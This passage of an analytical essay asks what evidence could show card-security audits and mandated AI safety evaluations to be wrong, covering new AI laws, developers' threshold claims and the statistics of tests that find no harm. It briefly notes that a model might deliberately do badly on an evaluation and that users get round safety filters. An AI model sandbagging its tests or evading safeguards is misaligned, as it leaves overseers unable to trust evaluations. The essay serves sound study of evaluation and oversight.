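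Breached firms also did worse on some specific rules. In Verizon's 2009 cases, 30% of breached firms met the requirement to replace the default passwords and settings that come with equipment, compared with 48% of Verizon's ordinary clients when first examined. This comparison is more persuasive than the count of zero because the use of a default password is less open to interpretation than overall compliance, though the result still depends on who examined the firms and how thoroughly.

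The reply is a better defence of the standard than of the audit. If nearly half of firms lapse within a year, or more than two-thirds within six months as Simonetti's figure implies, a certificate issued months ago is weak evidence of a firm's current security, yet it was all that banks and merchants could see when they consulted Visa's list of compliant firms.

### Checks from outside the card industry

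Researchers can also test the auditors without waiting for a theft. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020) examined six of the automated services that scan websites for weaknesses as part of the compliance process. In testbed experiments, all six would have certified shopping sites that were still vulnerable, and five did not follow the guidelines for approved scanners. Of the 1,203 real shopping sites the researchers then examined, 86% had at least one disqualifying weakness.

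They concluded that the standard was comprehensive but poorly enforced, which partly supports the industry's reply. Their figure also weakens the card companies' findings after breaches, because if most sites have a disqualifying fault, finding one at a breached firm is little evidence that it contributed to the breach. However, a website scan covers much less than a full assessment, and a weakness does not show that data was stolen.

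Insurers are well placed to supply the missing half of the table because they have records on customers who never make a claim. Breaches are common enough for this to work across many firms. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) cites a breach rate of about 1.5% a year for information firms, drawn from an analysis of 12,000 incidents. At that rate a single firm would wait 67 years on average for a breach, too long to learn from its own experience. But if a security control halved the risk, an insurer with about 3,100 customers that have the control and as many that lack it would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from one year of claims.

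The insurer must know which customers really have the control, but customers can exaggerate their security to get a discount. The study works out when an insurer should pay for an audit after an incident. If insurers check only then, they know the true state of the firms that made claims but must take everyone else's word, which is the same imbalance as in Verizon's figures. The study also assumes how well controls work instead of measuring it from claims. For instance, it assumes that a firewall cuts the chance of a breach by 80%, a number from earlier work on the cost of security.

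### What the thefts could correct

Of the five feedback conditions, card security met the one requiring frequent outcomes, at least for the industry as a whole, but not the one requiring a stated prediction. The Council's claim that compliant firms cannot suffer a breach was specific enough to be proved false, but re-judging the compliance of breached firms removed every counterexample. After the Target theft, the Council's spokesman said that "compliance does not equal security", which is compatible with any number of breaches.

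Data breaches provided an independent record of thefts, but not of firms' compliance. Thefts came to light whether or not the firm had passed its audit, often because criminals used the stolen cards. But the compliance records were held by assessors whom the firms paid and investigators who worked for the card networks. Investigators could often trace how thieves got in, as they did at Target, but connecting a breach to the audit requires knowing which control failed and whether the assessor had checked it. Visa did not publish this information for Heartland.

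Breached firms had strong reasons to change. Heartland Payment Systems reported that the theft cost it $128.9 million before tax in 2009, and in a settlement announced with Visa it agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued Visa cards. It is less clear that anyone was obliged to change the audit. The Council can put assessors into a remediation programme, but Trustwave was not on the programme's list in April 2014, and the Council would not say whether it had ever received complaints or imposed sanctions.

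The standard changed in ways that fit the diagnosis of lapses. Version 3.2 introduced a rule that service providers have a process for detecting and reporting failures of critical security controls. The rule was good practice at first and became a requirement in February 2018. A firm that follows it should notice a broken control before the next yearly visit. But the rule applied only to service providers, so it would not have covered a retailer like Target.

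Losses had a clearer influence on the cards themselves. Clarke told the House hearing that British losses on card transactions fell from £219 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007, after banks there began replacing magnetic stripes with chips. Counterfeit fraud against British customers nevertheless rose by 46%, because criminals used the stolen data in countries that still relied on stripes. Counting these losses did not require deciding whether a merchant had been compliant, and the figures showed both that chips worked and where criminals could still get around them. After its own breach, Target brought its $100 million chip programme forward by more than six months.

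## What would show a mandated AI evaluation to be wrong?

A developer can break the new AI laws by skipping an evaluation it promised to run, or by lying about the result. In California and Illinois, a developer breaks no rule by making an honest and reasonable mistake about a model's dangers. Whether anyone could discover such a mistake depends on what the developer claimed, and developers have worded some recent claims so that almost nothing could contradict them.

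### Testing, publishing and auditing

Of the four main laws, only the European Union's requires evaluations directly. Since 2 August 2025, *Article 55* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act has applied to companies that offer general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", meaning very capable models whose dangers could spread widely. These companies must evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes attacking the models to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission could begin to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

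A company can show that it complies with Article 55 by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Under the code's safety chapter, the company writes a framework for finding, measuring and reducing severe risks, then carries it out and keeps it up to date. A company that does not follow the code must convince the Commission that it complies in some other way.

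California took a less direct route. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Most of its duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set capability thresholds and check models against them, but they choose both the thresholds and the tests. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The lawmakers wrote that the public needed "standardized, and objective reporting", yet two developers could comply using entirely different thresholds and tests.

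Lawmakers amended New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, to align it with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). An earlier version would have required developers to hire outside auditors, but lawmakers removed that requirement (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). On 6 July 2026, Illinois's governor signed what Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe as the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

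| Law | Evaluation | Framework | Independent audit | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Required directly | Through the voluntary code | None in Article 55 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | As the developer's own framework provides | Required and public | None | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | None | January 2027 |
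| Illinois SB 315 | As the developer's own framework provides | Required and public from 2028 | Yearly from 2028 | January 2027 |

All four laws also require developers to report certain incidents. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that also covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it, as NDTV Profit reported that month in *'Robust Internal Control'*.

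The Illinois auditors will have some protection that the card industry's assessors seem to have lacked. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and must have people with technical expertise in AI safety. But the developer still picks and pays the auditor.

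The auditor has to report whether the developer substantially complied with the law, which includes following the developer's own framework. A developer that correctly ran a useless test could therefore still pass. An expert auditor might well notice the problem, but the law requires recommendations on ensuring compliance, not on choosing a better test.

### Who must change a test that fails?

None of these AI laws sets a pass mark. The 1996 rules for banks defined both the test and its penalties in numbers, but the AI laws rely on current good practice. This is sensible for a young field, because a particular test written into a statute would probably be out of date within a year, and developers could train their models to do well on it.

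The EU code goes furthest in describing good practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), its signatories must use at least state-of-the-art *elicitation*, the methods testers use to draw out everything a model can do. They may have to give the model better tools, more computing time or extra training, and their effort should match what a likely attacker could manage.

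This rule addresses failures like the early test of GPT-4 Turbo, whose score rose sharply once another team gave the model better tools. A developer would not meet the code if it ignored available tools of this kind, but would meet it if it tested the model before anyone had built them, even though it would publish the same misleadingly low score in either case.

The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) allows signatories to use less advanced methods if these can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. Few signatories could honestly claim that for a very capable model. If Barnett and Thiergart are right that evaluations can't show that a model lacks an ability, less advanced evaluations can't either.

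The duty to revise a poor test falls mostly on the developer. California requires the developer to review its framework every year and update it "as appropriate". If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The framework must also describe any criteria that trigger an update, but the developer writes those criteria. The framework rules in California and Illinois don't require a developer to change an evaluation after an incident shows that the evaluation missed a danger.

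Public bodies also have duties, but these concern the laws more than the tests. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must report each year on which models and developers the law should cover (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). These reviews are needed because DeepSeek's models fell below the computing threshold, although US government testers found them far easier to hijack than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. From 2029, the Illinois emergency management agency must publish yearly summaries of incidents and recommend any changes to the Act. New York's Department of Financial Services may issue regulations, which could include rules on evaluations, but this power is weaker than the Basel requirement that a supervisor respond at the tenth exception.

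California and Illinois both ban materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Without this exception, lawyers would advise developers to publish as little as possible. But it also means that a court could clear a developer without deciding whether its evaluation was right.

Developers have another reason to be vague. Under California's law, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, so a precise promise is riskier than a loose one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining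 how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" that the company had not defined measurably. Many frameworks said only that the company "may consider" important steps such as pausing development.

These scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, and another group might have weighted the criteria differently. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that some discretion may be practical while the science is uncertain. But a company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so scientific uncertainty can't explain all the vagueness. They add that it is unclear what would count as a violation under California's law.

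### From a threat scenario to a safeguard

An evaluation involves a series of steps, and a mistake at any of them can make the conclusion wrong. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out most of these steps and argues that developers should have to state and defend the assumption behind each one. The table adds the choice of threshold and safeguards. Its example is an invented evaluation of whether a model would help criminals break into company networks.

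| Step | Invented example | Assumption | What would show the assumption to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | An unskilled criminal uses the model to attack a company | Evaluators have thought of every serious way to misuse the model | Someone does serious harm in a way they never considered |
| Proxy task | The model attacks a practice network | A model that can do the real attack can also do the practice one | A model fails in practice but succeeds against a real network |
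| Score | The model succeeds in 3 of 40 attempts | Testers saw the model at its best | Better tools raise the score to 30 of 40 |
| Threshold judgement | The developer places the model below its danger level | A model with this score gives criminals little help | Criminals with the model do far better than those without it |
| Safeguard | The developer releases the model with ordinary filters | The filters are strong enough for a model of this ability | Users regularly get round the filters and do serious harm |

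The *proxy task* stands in for something too dangerous or too slow to test directly. A low score is reassuring only if any model capable of the real attack could also do the proxy task. For example, a model that has learned to break in by impersonating staff on the telephone may fail on a practice network that requires password guessing and still be dangerous. A high score can also mislead, because a model might beat a simple practice network and be useless against a well-defended one.

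Barnett and Thiergart find these assumptions easier to defend for human misuse, because evaluators can have advantages that most attackers lack, such as a copy of the model without its safety training. That advantage disappears if someone steals the model. Barnett and Thiergart currently see no way to justify the assumptions for harm that a model might do on its own initiative, because the model might use methods no person had thought of or deliberately do badly on the test.

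The difficulty at the first step remains despite progress since 2024. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) still describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, especially for models whose abilities depend on the tools and instructions that users give them. They report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways someone could misuse their systems. Without such a list, a developer can hardly claim to have considered every serious misuse.

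A long chain of assumptions can be weak even if each one looks sound. If five independent assumptions each have a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Having many assumptions also gives a developer several ways to explain a failure. After a real attack, it could say that the evaluation was accurate but a filter malfunctioned, much as the card companies said that the standard was sound but the merchant had stopped complying with it. To prevent this, the developer would have to record its assumptions before the release, including how much it expected the filters to achieve.

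Testers can check some of these assumptions without a disaster. They can check the score by trying better tools, and the proxy by using practice networks of different designs. Finding a threat scenario that everyone overlooked is much harder, because no one knows where to look.

Developers also use evaluations to predict what their next models will be able to do. They look for *precursor capabilities*, less dangerous abilities that they expect to appear first, and plan to stop or add protection when they see them. This works only if the precursor does appear first, and early enough for somebody to notice. Barnett and Thiergart saw no reliable way to know either in advance, and no track record of accurate forecasts. But developers could learn from wrong forecasts without anyone coming to harm. If a new model has a dangerous ability and the previous model showed no sign of the precursor, the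 forecast was wrong, and the developer can discover this in its own laboratory.

### Two threshold decisions

A *system card* is a developer's document describing a new model and the tests run on it. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* stated that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". *Uplift* is how much better people do a task with the model than with the other tools they have. Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons.

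The statement about uplift is easier to test. If well-funded teams using the model did no better than similar teams without it, on tasks that both sides accepted as realistic, that would cast serious doubt on the statement. The judgement about CB-2 is a claim that the model lacks an ability, so one clear counterexample would refute it. Outside experts might get the model to solve a design problem that only a maker of novel weapons would need to solve. Investigators might also trace a new kind of weapon to someone who had used the model, though only after many other things had gone wrong.

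Even then, people could disagree about what "novel" means. If an attacker used the model to make a small change to a known agent, Anthropic's critics could call the result a novel weapon while Anthropic called it a known one. The dispute would be much easier to settle if the company had already published examples of what it counts as novel and what it doesn't.

State law leaves similar room for argument. California and Illinois count a risk as catastrophic only if the model would "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Both exclude information that was publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, which is fair to developers because a model that repeats such information adds little danger. But to show that a risk assessment was wrong, an investigator would need to know what the attacker could have done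 without the model, and the attacker may be dead or unwilling to say.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capability. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model could reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help.

This claim is that the model has an ability, so OpenAI could support it by demonstrating that ability. The claim would be wrong if the test systems were easier to break into than real ones, if the model had seen the answers in training, or if a person had supplied a decisive step. It would be in serious doubt if skilled outsiders with full access repeatedly failed to reproduce the result.

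Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber abilities. Because of that restriction, a year without attacks would not show that the model's Critical rating was wrong. If a tester misused the model to attack a power company, the attack would be evidence against the restriction but would tend to confirm the rating.

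### The trouble with "cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026, before it called Astra Critical, OpenAI said only that it "cannot rule out" that the model would reach that level, according to Reuters in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). That statement could have been true whatever Astra turned out to be able to do, because it describes OpenAI's evidence. To contradict it, someone would have to show that the evidence available in August did rule the danger out.

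Evaluations can't prove that an ability is absent, so a developer could say the same of almost any powerful model. The phrase fits both a model with a 1% chance of being dangerous and one with a 70% chance. Readers may guess that OpenAI was more worried about Astra than about its other models, but they can't tell how much more.

A precautionary rating is hard to test because it is a decision about how to handle a model. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated the model as High in cyber capability, one level below Critical, as a precaution. A later finding that the model was less capable than feared would show that the precaution had been unnecessary, but not that OpenAI had been wrong to take it.

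There is a good argument for such decisions. Suppose a precaution costs $100 million and would prevent a $10 billion disaster. It is worth taking if the chance of the disaster is greater than 1% ($100 million divided by $10 billion). At 2%, the expected loss without the precaution is $200 million, twice its cost, yet 49 of every 50 such precautions would turn out to have been needless. A developer that waited until it was sure would save $100 million in each of those 49 cases and cause a $10 billion disaster in the other.

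So a false alarm doesn't show that the developer chose badly. But the argument depends on the 2%. If the real chance were 0.01%, the expected loss would be $1 million and the precaution would be a waste, which matters if the precaution keeps a useful tool from people who defend computer networks. A developer that gives no probability can defend taking or omitting any precaution.

Even if a developer stated the probability that a model is dangerous, a single decision would be hard to check. If the probability were 2% each time, about one model in 50 would be expected to be dangerous, and a developer makes only a few such decisions a year. Further testing is a quicker check. OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a definite Critical rating in less than four weeks. A developer could treat a model as dangerous immediately and commit to a date for reporting whether it is. Without that deadline,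 the precautionary rating may remove the developer's main reason to finish testing.

### A claim that could be scored

The claim that a model gives no serious help towards a mass-casualty weapon goes almost untested by events. A developer could replace part of it with something like this invented version:

> We will give 100 biology graduates the same laboratory-planning problem, based on a harmless organism. Fifty, picked at random, will use our model without its safeguards, and the rest will have only textbooks and a search engine. Three outside biologists will judge the answers without knowing who used the model. We think there is a 95% chance that the model group's success rate will be less than 15 percentage points above the other group's. We will publish the result by 30 June 2027, and if the gap is 15 points or more, we will adopt the safeguards for our next threshold within 30 days.

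The result could count against this claim. If the model gives no help and a fifth of people solve the problem either way, a gap of at least 15 points will appear by chance only about 3% of the time. If the model raises the success rate from 20% to 50%, a gap that large will appear about 95% of the time. The claim also specifies a judge, a deadline and what the developer will do if it is wrong. A 95% forecast should fail one time in twenty, so someone would have to score a series of such claims to assess the developer's judgement.

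The rewritten claim is narrower than the original, since it covers graduates rather than experts and planning rather than laboratory work. It still assumes that a problem about a harmless organism is a good proxy for one about a weapon. Barnett and Thiergart would have the developer publish that assumption too and defend it before outside experts. Under their proposal, regulation could halt development of a high-risk model if the experts were not convinced. Since they think nobody can yet justify several of the assumptions, this could stop work on the most capable models altogether. Requiring developers only to publish such predictions would be far less drastic, but none of the four laws clearly requires even that.

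## How much experience without a catastrophe would count as evidence?

A developer that has published no prediction can still point out that people have used its models for years without a catastrophe. This is some evidence of safety, but it is weak if catastrophes would be rare even with unsafe models. A short calculation shows roughly how weak.

### The rule of three

Surgeons face the same problem on a smaller scale. A surgeon who has performed an operation 300 times without a death may conclude that it is safe. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) warns against this conclusion and recommends the *rule of three*, from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

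Suppose every operation carries the same risk of death, p, and the operations are independent. The chance of n operations without a death is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For a small risk, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3, and

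p ≈ 3/n

For the surgeon with 300 operations, the bound is 1%. The true risk may be far lower, even zero. But if it were higher than 1%, the surgeon would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through all 300 without a death. The approximation works well once n is above about 30.

The same rule applies to AI developers if each trial is a *developer-year*, meaning one developer with its models in use for one year. Bounding the rate of catastrophes below 1 in 1,000 per developer-year takes about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, since 3/n must equal 0.001. Ten developers would need 300 years to accumulate that many, while a bank collects 3,000 trading days in about twelve years. A limit of 1 in 1,000 is not especially strict, since ten developers that only just met it would together cause about one catastrophe a century.

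The table gives the chance of a record without any catastrophe for several true rates.

| True rate per developer-year | 10 developer-years | 100 developer-years | 3,000 developer-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 74% |

Ten developer-years without a catastrophe are likely whether the rate is 1 catastrophe per 100 developer-years (90%) or 1 per 1,000 (99%). Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should then put the chance of the higher one at 48%. Starting from equal odds, it would take about 255 developer-years without a catastrophe to make the lower rate ten times as likely as the higher one. A single catastrophe within the first ten developer-years is nearly ten times as likely at the higher rate, so it would shift the odds almost as far in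 the other direction.

A short record without a catastrophe can still rule out very high rates. If the chance of a catastrophe were above about 26% per developer-year, the chance of seeing none in ten developer-years would be less than 5%. Such a record would be evidence against the prediction that every developer will cause a catastrophe within a year or two, but few people who worry about AI expect anything like that.

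These figures are probably too generous. Developers use similar training methods and face the same attackers, so a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's in the same week. Ten developers observed for a year may therefore provide far fewer than ten independent trials. The calculation also assumes that someone would notice a catastrophe and connect it to an AI model.

### Clean test results

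Evaluators can run thousands of test prompts in the time it takes to gather one developer-year of experience. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied the mathematics behind the rule of three to these tests. If a model gives no harmful answer to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used test set, its rate of harmful answers is below about 1 in 174 with 95% confidence. The same result on the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined, which has 2,100 prompts, gives a bound of 1 in 701.

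Kaur also calculated how much a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. In the calculation, the evaluator initially thinks a model is equally likely to give harmful answers at some rate p or at half that rate. Kaur chose half because developers' safety reports most commonly claim a 50% improvement. If p is 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting no harmful answers from 520 prompts is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one, so a clean run should reduce the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%. If p is 1 in 100, the same result should reduce it to about 7%, because a model with that rate would almost certainly have given at least one harmful answer.

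So a clean result can be informative, but only when harmful answers would be common enough to show up. The lowest rate at which it can be informative is approximately

p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N(1 − r))

Here N is the largest number of prompts the evaluator can run, and r is the lower rate divided by the higher one. The evaluator chooses τ, the factor by which a clean result must multiply the odds that the higher rate is the true one. With N at 100,000, r at one half and τ at one half, the boundary is about 1 in 72,000. If the higher rate is below that, 100,000 clean prompts can't halve the odds that it is the true rate.

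The table gives the number of clean prompts Kaur calculated for several purposes. In each column, the evaluator compares the stated rate with half that rate.

| Purpose of the clean result | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Have less than a 5% chance at the higher rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
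| Cut the odds of the higher rate to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds of the higher rate to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Each number in the second row is about three divided by the rate, which is the rule of three again. Which row to use depends on how harmful a mistake would be. A regulator that starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than a needless delay should use the last row. AdvBench is too small to meet that row's requirement, even at a rate of 1 in 100.

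Low rates can still matter when many people make dangerous requests. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1 such request in 100,000, a million requests will produce about ten harmful answers. Nobody has good measurements of how often models help with biological or other mass-casualty weapons, so Kaur doesn't claim that the rate falls below the boundary. Kaur argues that if it does, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of looking for reassurance in larger sets of prompts.

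Kaur rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and the figures for common harms support this. For rare harms, a clean result is much weaker evidence than a bad one. If the higher of the two rates being compared is 1 in 10,000, a clean run of 520 prompts changes the odds by less than 3%, while a single harmful answer nearly doubles them.

All these numbers hold only if the prompts are independent. Test writers often produce a family of prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between answers within it. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they would provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts.

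It can even be unclear what counts as one trial. In 2023 Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. According to Kaur, the company sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers could estimate the share of prompts that produced a harmful answer, but not how often a given prompt would produce one.

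The other assumption is that the rate of harmful answers is fixed. But the rate depends on the model, who writes the prompts, and how strict the grading is. A thousand harmless answers to one set of prompts don't set an upper limit on the rate for a very different set, and attackers write their own prompts. Skilled testers who adapt their attacks can learn more per attempt than they would from a fixed list of prompts, if they have checked their methods on a model known to be dangerous.

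### What software engineers found

Engineers reached similar conclusions about aircraft software decades ago. The usual requirement for a critical system on a civil airliner was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that even a system at that level has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many such systems.

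In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for this kind of reliability. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight fails on average once in ten billion hours. An engineer testing one copy would expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate. Butler and Finelli assumed a constant failure rate and noted that a changing one would need even more testing.

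Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, which leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli projected the debugging of six experimental programs forward and found that the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

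Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude from a period without failures. In their model, after a quiet period of length t₀, the chance of a further quiet period of length t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After ten developer-years without a catastrophe, this gives an even chance of another ten without one and a 9% chance of another hundred. Littlewood and Strigini conceded that such complete ignorance is unrealistic because it treats every failure rate, however high, as equally likely. They therefore considered an engineer who already had an opinion about the program. In one example, the engineer ran it for 1,000 hours without a failure and concluded that it had an even chance of running a million more without one. The engineer must have put that chance at about 46% before the test began.

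### Evidence from before the test

People usually know something before testing starts. An engineer may have built similar systems, and an AI developer may have tested smaller models trained in the same way. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that this knowledge is especially valuable when nobody has yet seen the event. Leaving it out to be cautious can backfire when the resulting upper bounds are used in further calculations.

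Adding the upper bounds for separate hazards can overstate the total risk. Suppose a company faces ten different hazards and has seen none of them cause harm in 300 trials. The rule of three gives a bound of 1% for each hazard, so adding the bounds gives a total risk of up to 10% per trial. But those 300 trials involved no harm of any kind, so the rule also gives a bound of 1% for the total. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the related point that the rule's pessimism compounds when people combine several estimates. A regulator that added the bounds for many AI risks could demand precautions that the evidence doesn't justify.

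Engineers also disagreed about how widely the negative result applied. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is probably not practical in every case. If standards leave out such numbers for that reason, an engineer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli had also allowed an exception: if a system receives only one input a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to 16 days. They thought few real-time systems would benefit, because a slower system usually needs more time to process each input.

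AI evaluators are closer to this exception than aircraft engineers were, because they can send a model prompts far faster than dangerous users would turn up. But speed solves only part of the problem. Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about the tests themselves had become more important, such as whether the software that judged the answers was right. Similarly, testing an AI model with 100,000 prompts provides little evidence of safety if the automatic grader can't recognise a dangerous answer.

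They also denied ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. The limit depends on the system and on what else people know about it. They recommended treating good engineering practice as evidence that a program may have no faults, and so would never fail however long it ran, rather than as evidence of a particular failure rate.

A similar argument could help an AI developer who already has good reason to think a model lacks a dangerous ability. Suppose an expert is 90% sure a model can't help with a certain weapon, and thinks that if it can, it will do so on about 1 prompt in 1,000. After 520 clean prompts, the expert should be about 94% sure. The expert had most of that confidence before the test, which added only a little. Someone who started at 50% would reach only 63%.

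The conclusion then depends on whether the expert's 90% is justified. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence that recommended software practices worked. Nobody was recording how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Littlewood and Strigini warned against falling back on compliance schemes that give people little reason to learn. The AI laws carry the same risk because a developer can comply by running a useless test.

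### New models restart the count

The developer-year calculation treats each year as a repeat of the same trial, but developers now replace their models within months. For example, a period without a catastrophe while GPT-5.3-Codex was in use provides little evidence about the risk from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI gave a higher cyber rating, if the danger comes from abilities that only Astra has.

Suppose ten developers each replace their model every six months. Each generation of models provides only five developer-years of experience. By the exact version of the rule of three, five developer-years without a catastrophe can rule out only catastrophe rates above about 45%. If nothing carried over from one generation to the next, this bound would never improve.

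Some experience presumably carries over. If it lost half its value with each new generation, the developers would have five developer-years from the current generation, the equivalent of 2.5 from the previous one, 1.25 from the one before that, and so on. The total would never exceed ten, even after a century without a catastrophe. If nine-tenths of the value carried over each time, the limit would be 50, still far below 3,000.

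Nobody knows what fraction of the experience with one system should count as evidence about another. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that engineers had no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software were, so they couldn't calculate how far experience with one applied to the other. Even a perfect record with similar products supports only a modest claim. If an observer with no prior opinion sees a method succeed n times out of n, the estimated chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer with eight releases that everyone accepted as safe could claim a 90% chance that the ninth would be safe too.

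Experience carries over best when each version differs only slightly from the last and stays in use long enough to build its own record. Engineers have made some non-software systems very reliable this way. Even in those systems, strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to a part that wasn't designed for it. Software repairs can introduce new faults, and Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that in some large systems a repair eventually becomes as likely to make things worse as better.

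The same caution applies to safeguards. If a developer changes a filter after users find a way round it, the new filter should stop that trick but might let through something the old one blocked, so the old filter's record is little evidence that the new one is safe. Attackers also learn from one another, so the risk can grow even while the model and its filters stay the same.

Serious harm from one model may be better evidence about later models than a period without harm. If someone causes serious harm with one model, a more capable successor can probably give the same help unless the developer improves the safeguards. A year without harm doesn't show that the successor will be safe, because it may be able to do things its predecessor couldn't.

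### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Even a very long record might mislead if some catastrophes would have left nobody to record them. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that estimates of natural disaster risk based on Earth's history will be too low for disasters that could have wiped out humanity or its ancestors. "Anthropic" here refers to the existence of observers, not to the AI company.

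Their simplest example is a volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a million years and that humans have a 10% chance of surviving. Of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have the eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also be alive on the 500 planets without an eruption, so only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9%, would have one in their past. Inhabitants who took 9% as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

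In general, if P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q the chance of surviving it, the factor is

(1 − P + PQ) / Q

The factor by which the historical record understates a catastrophe's probability grows without limit as Q, the probability that humanity would survive the catastrophe, approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that history gives no reliable estimate of the probability of events that would certainly cause human extinction.

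Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this overlooks a second piece of evidence, which is that people have survived. If another 1,000 planets had only a 5% chance of an eruption in each million years, people would still be alive on about 631 of them after ten million years, but on only two or three of the original 1,000. Someone who finds that humans have lasted that long should therefore strongly suspect that the risk is low. According to Thomas, this cancels the underestimate, so the historical frequency is a good guide if the record is long enough.

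The cancellation also appears in a formula that Ćirković and colleagues give themselves. If each of N periods has a chance α of a disaster, and each disaster has a chance β of killing everyone, the chance of surviving with k disasters in the past is

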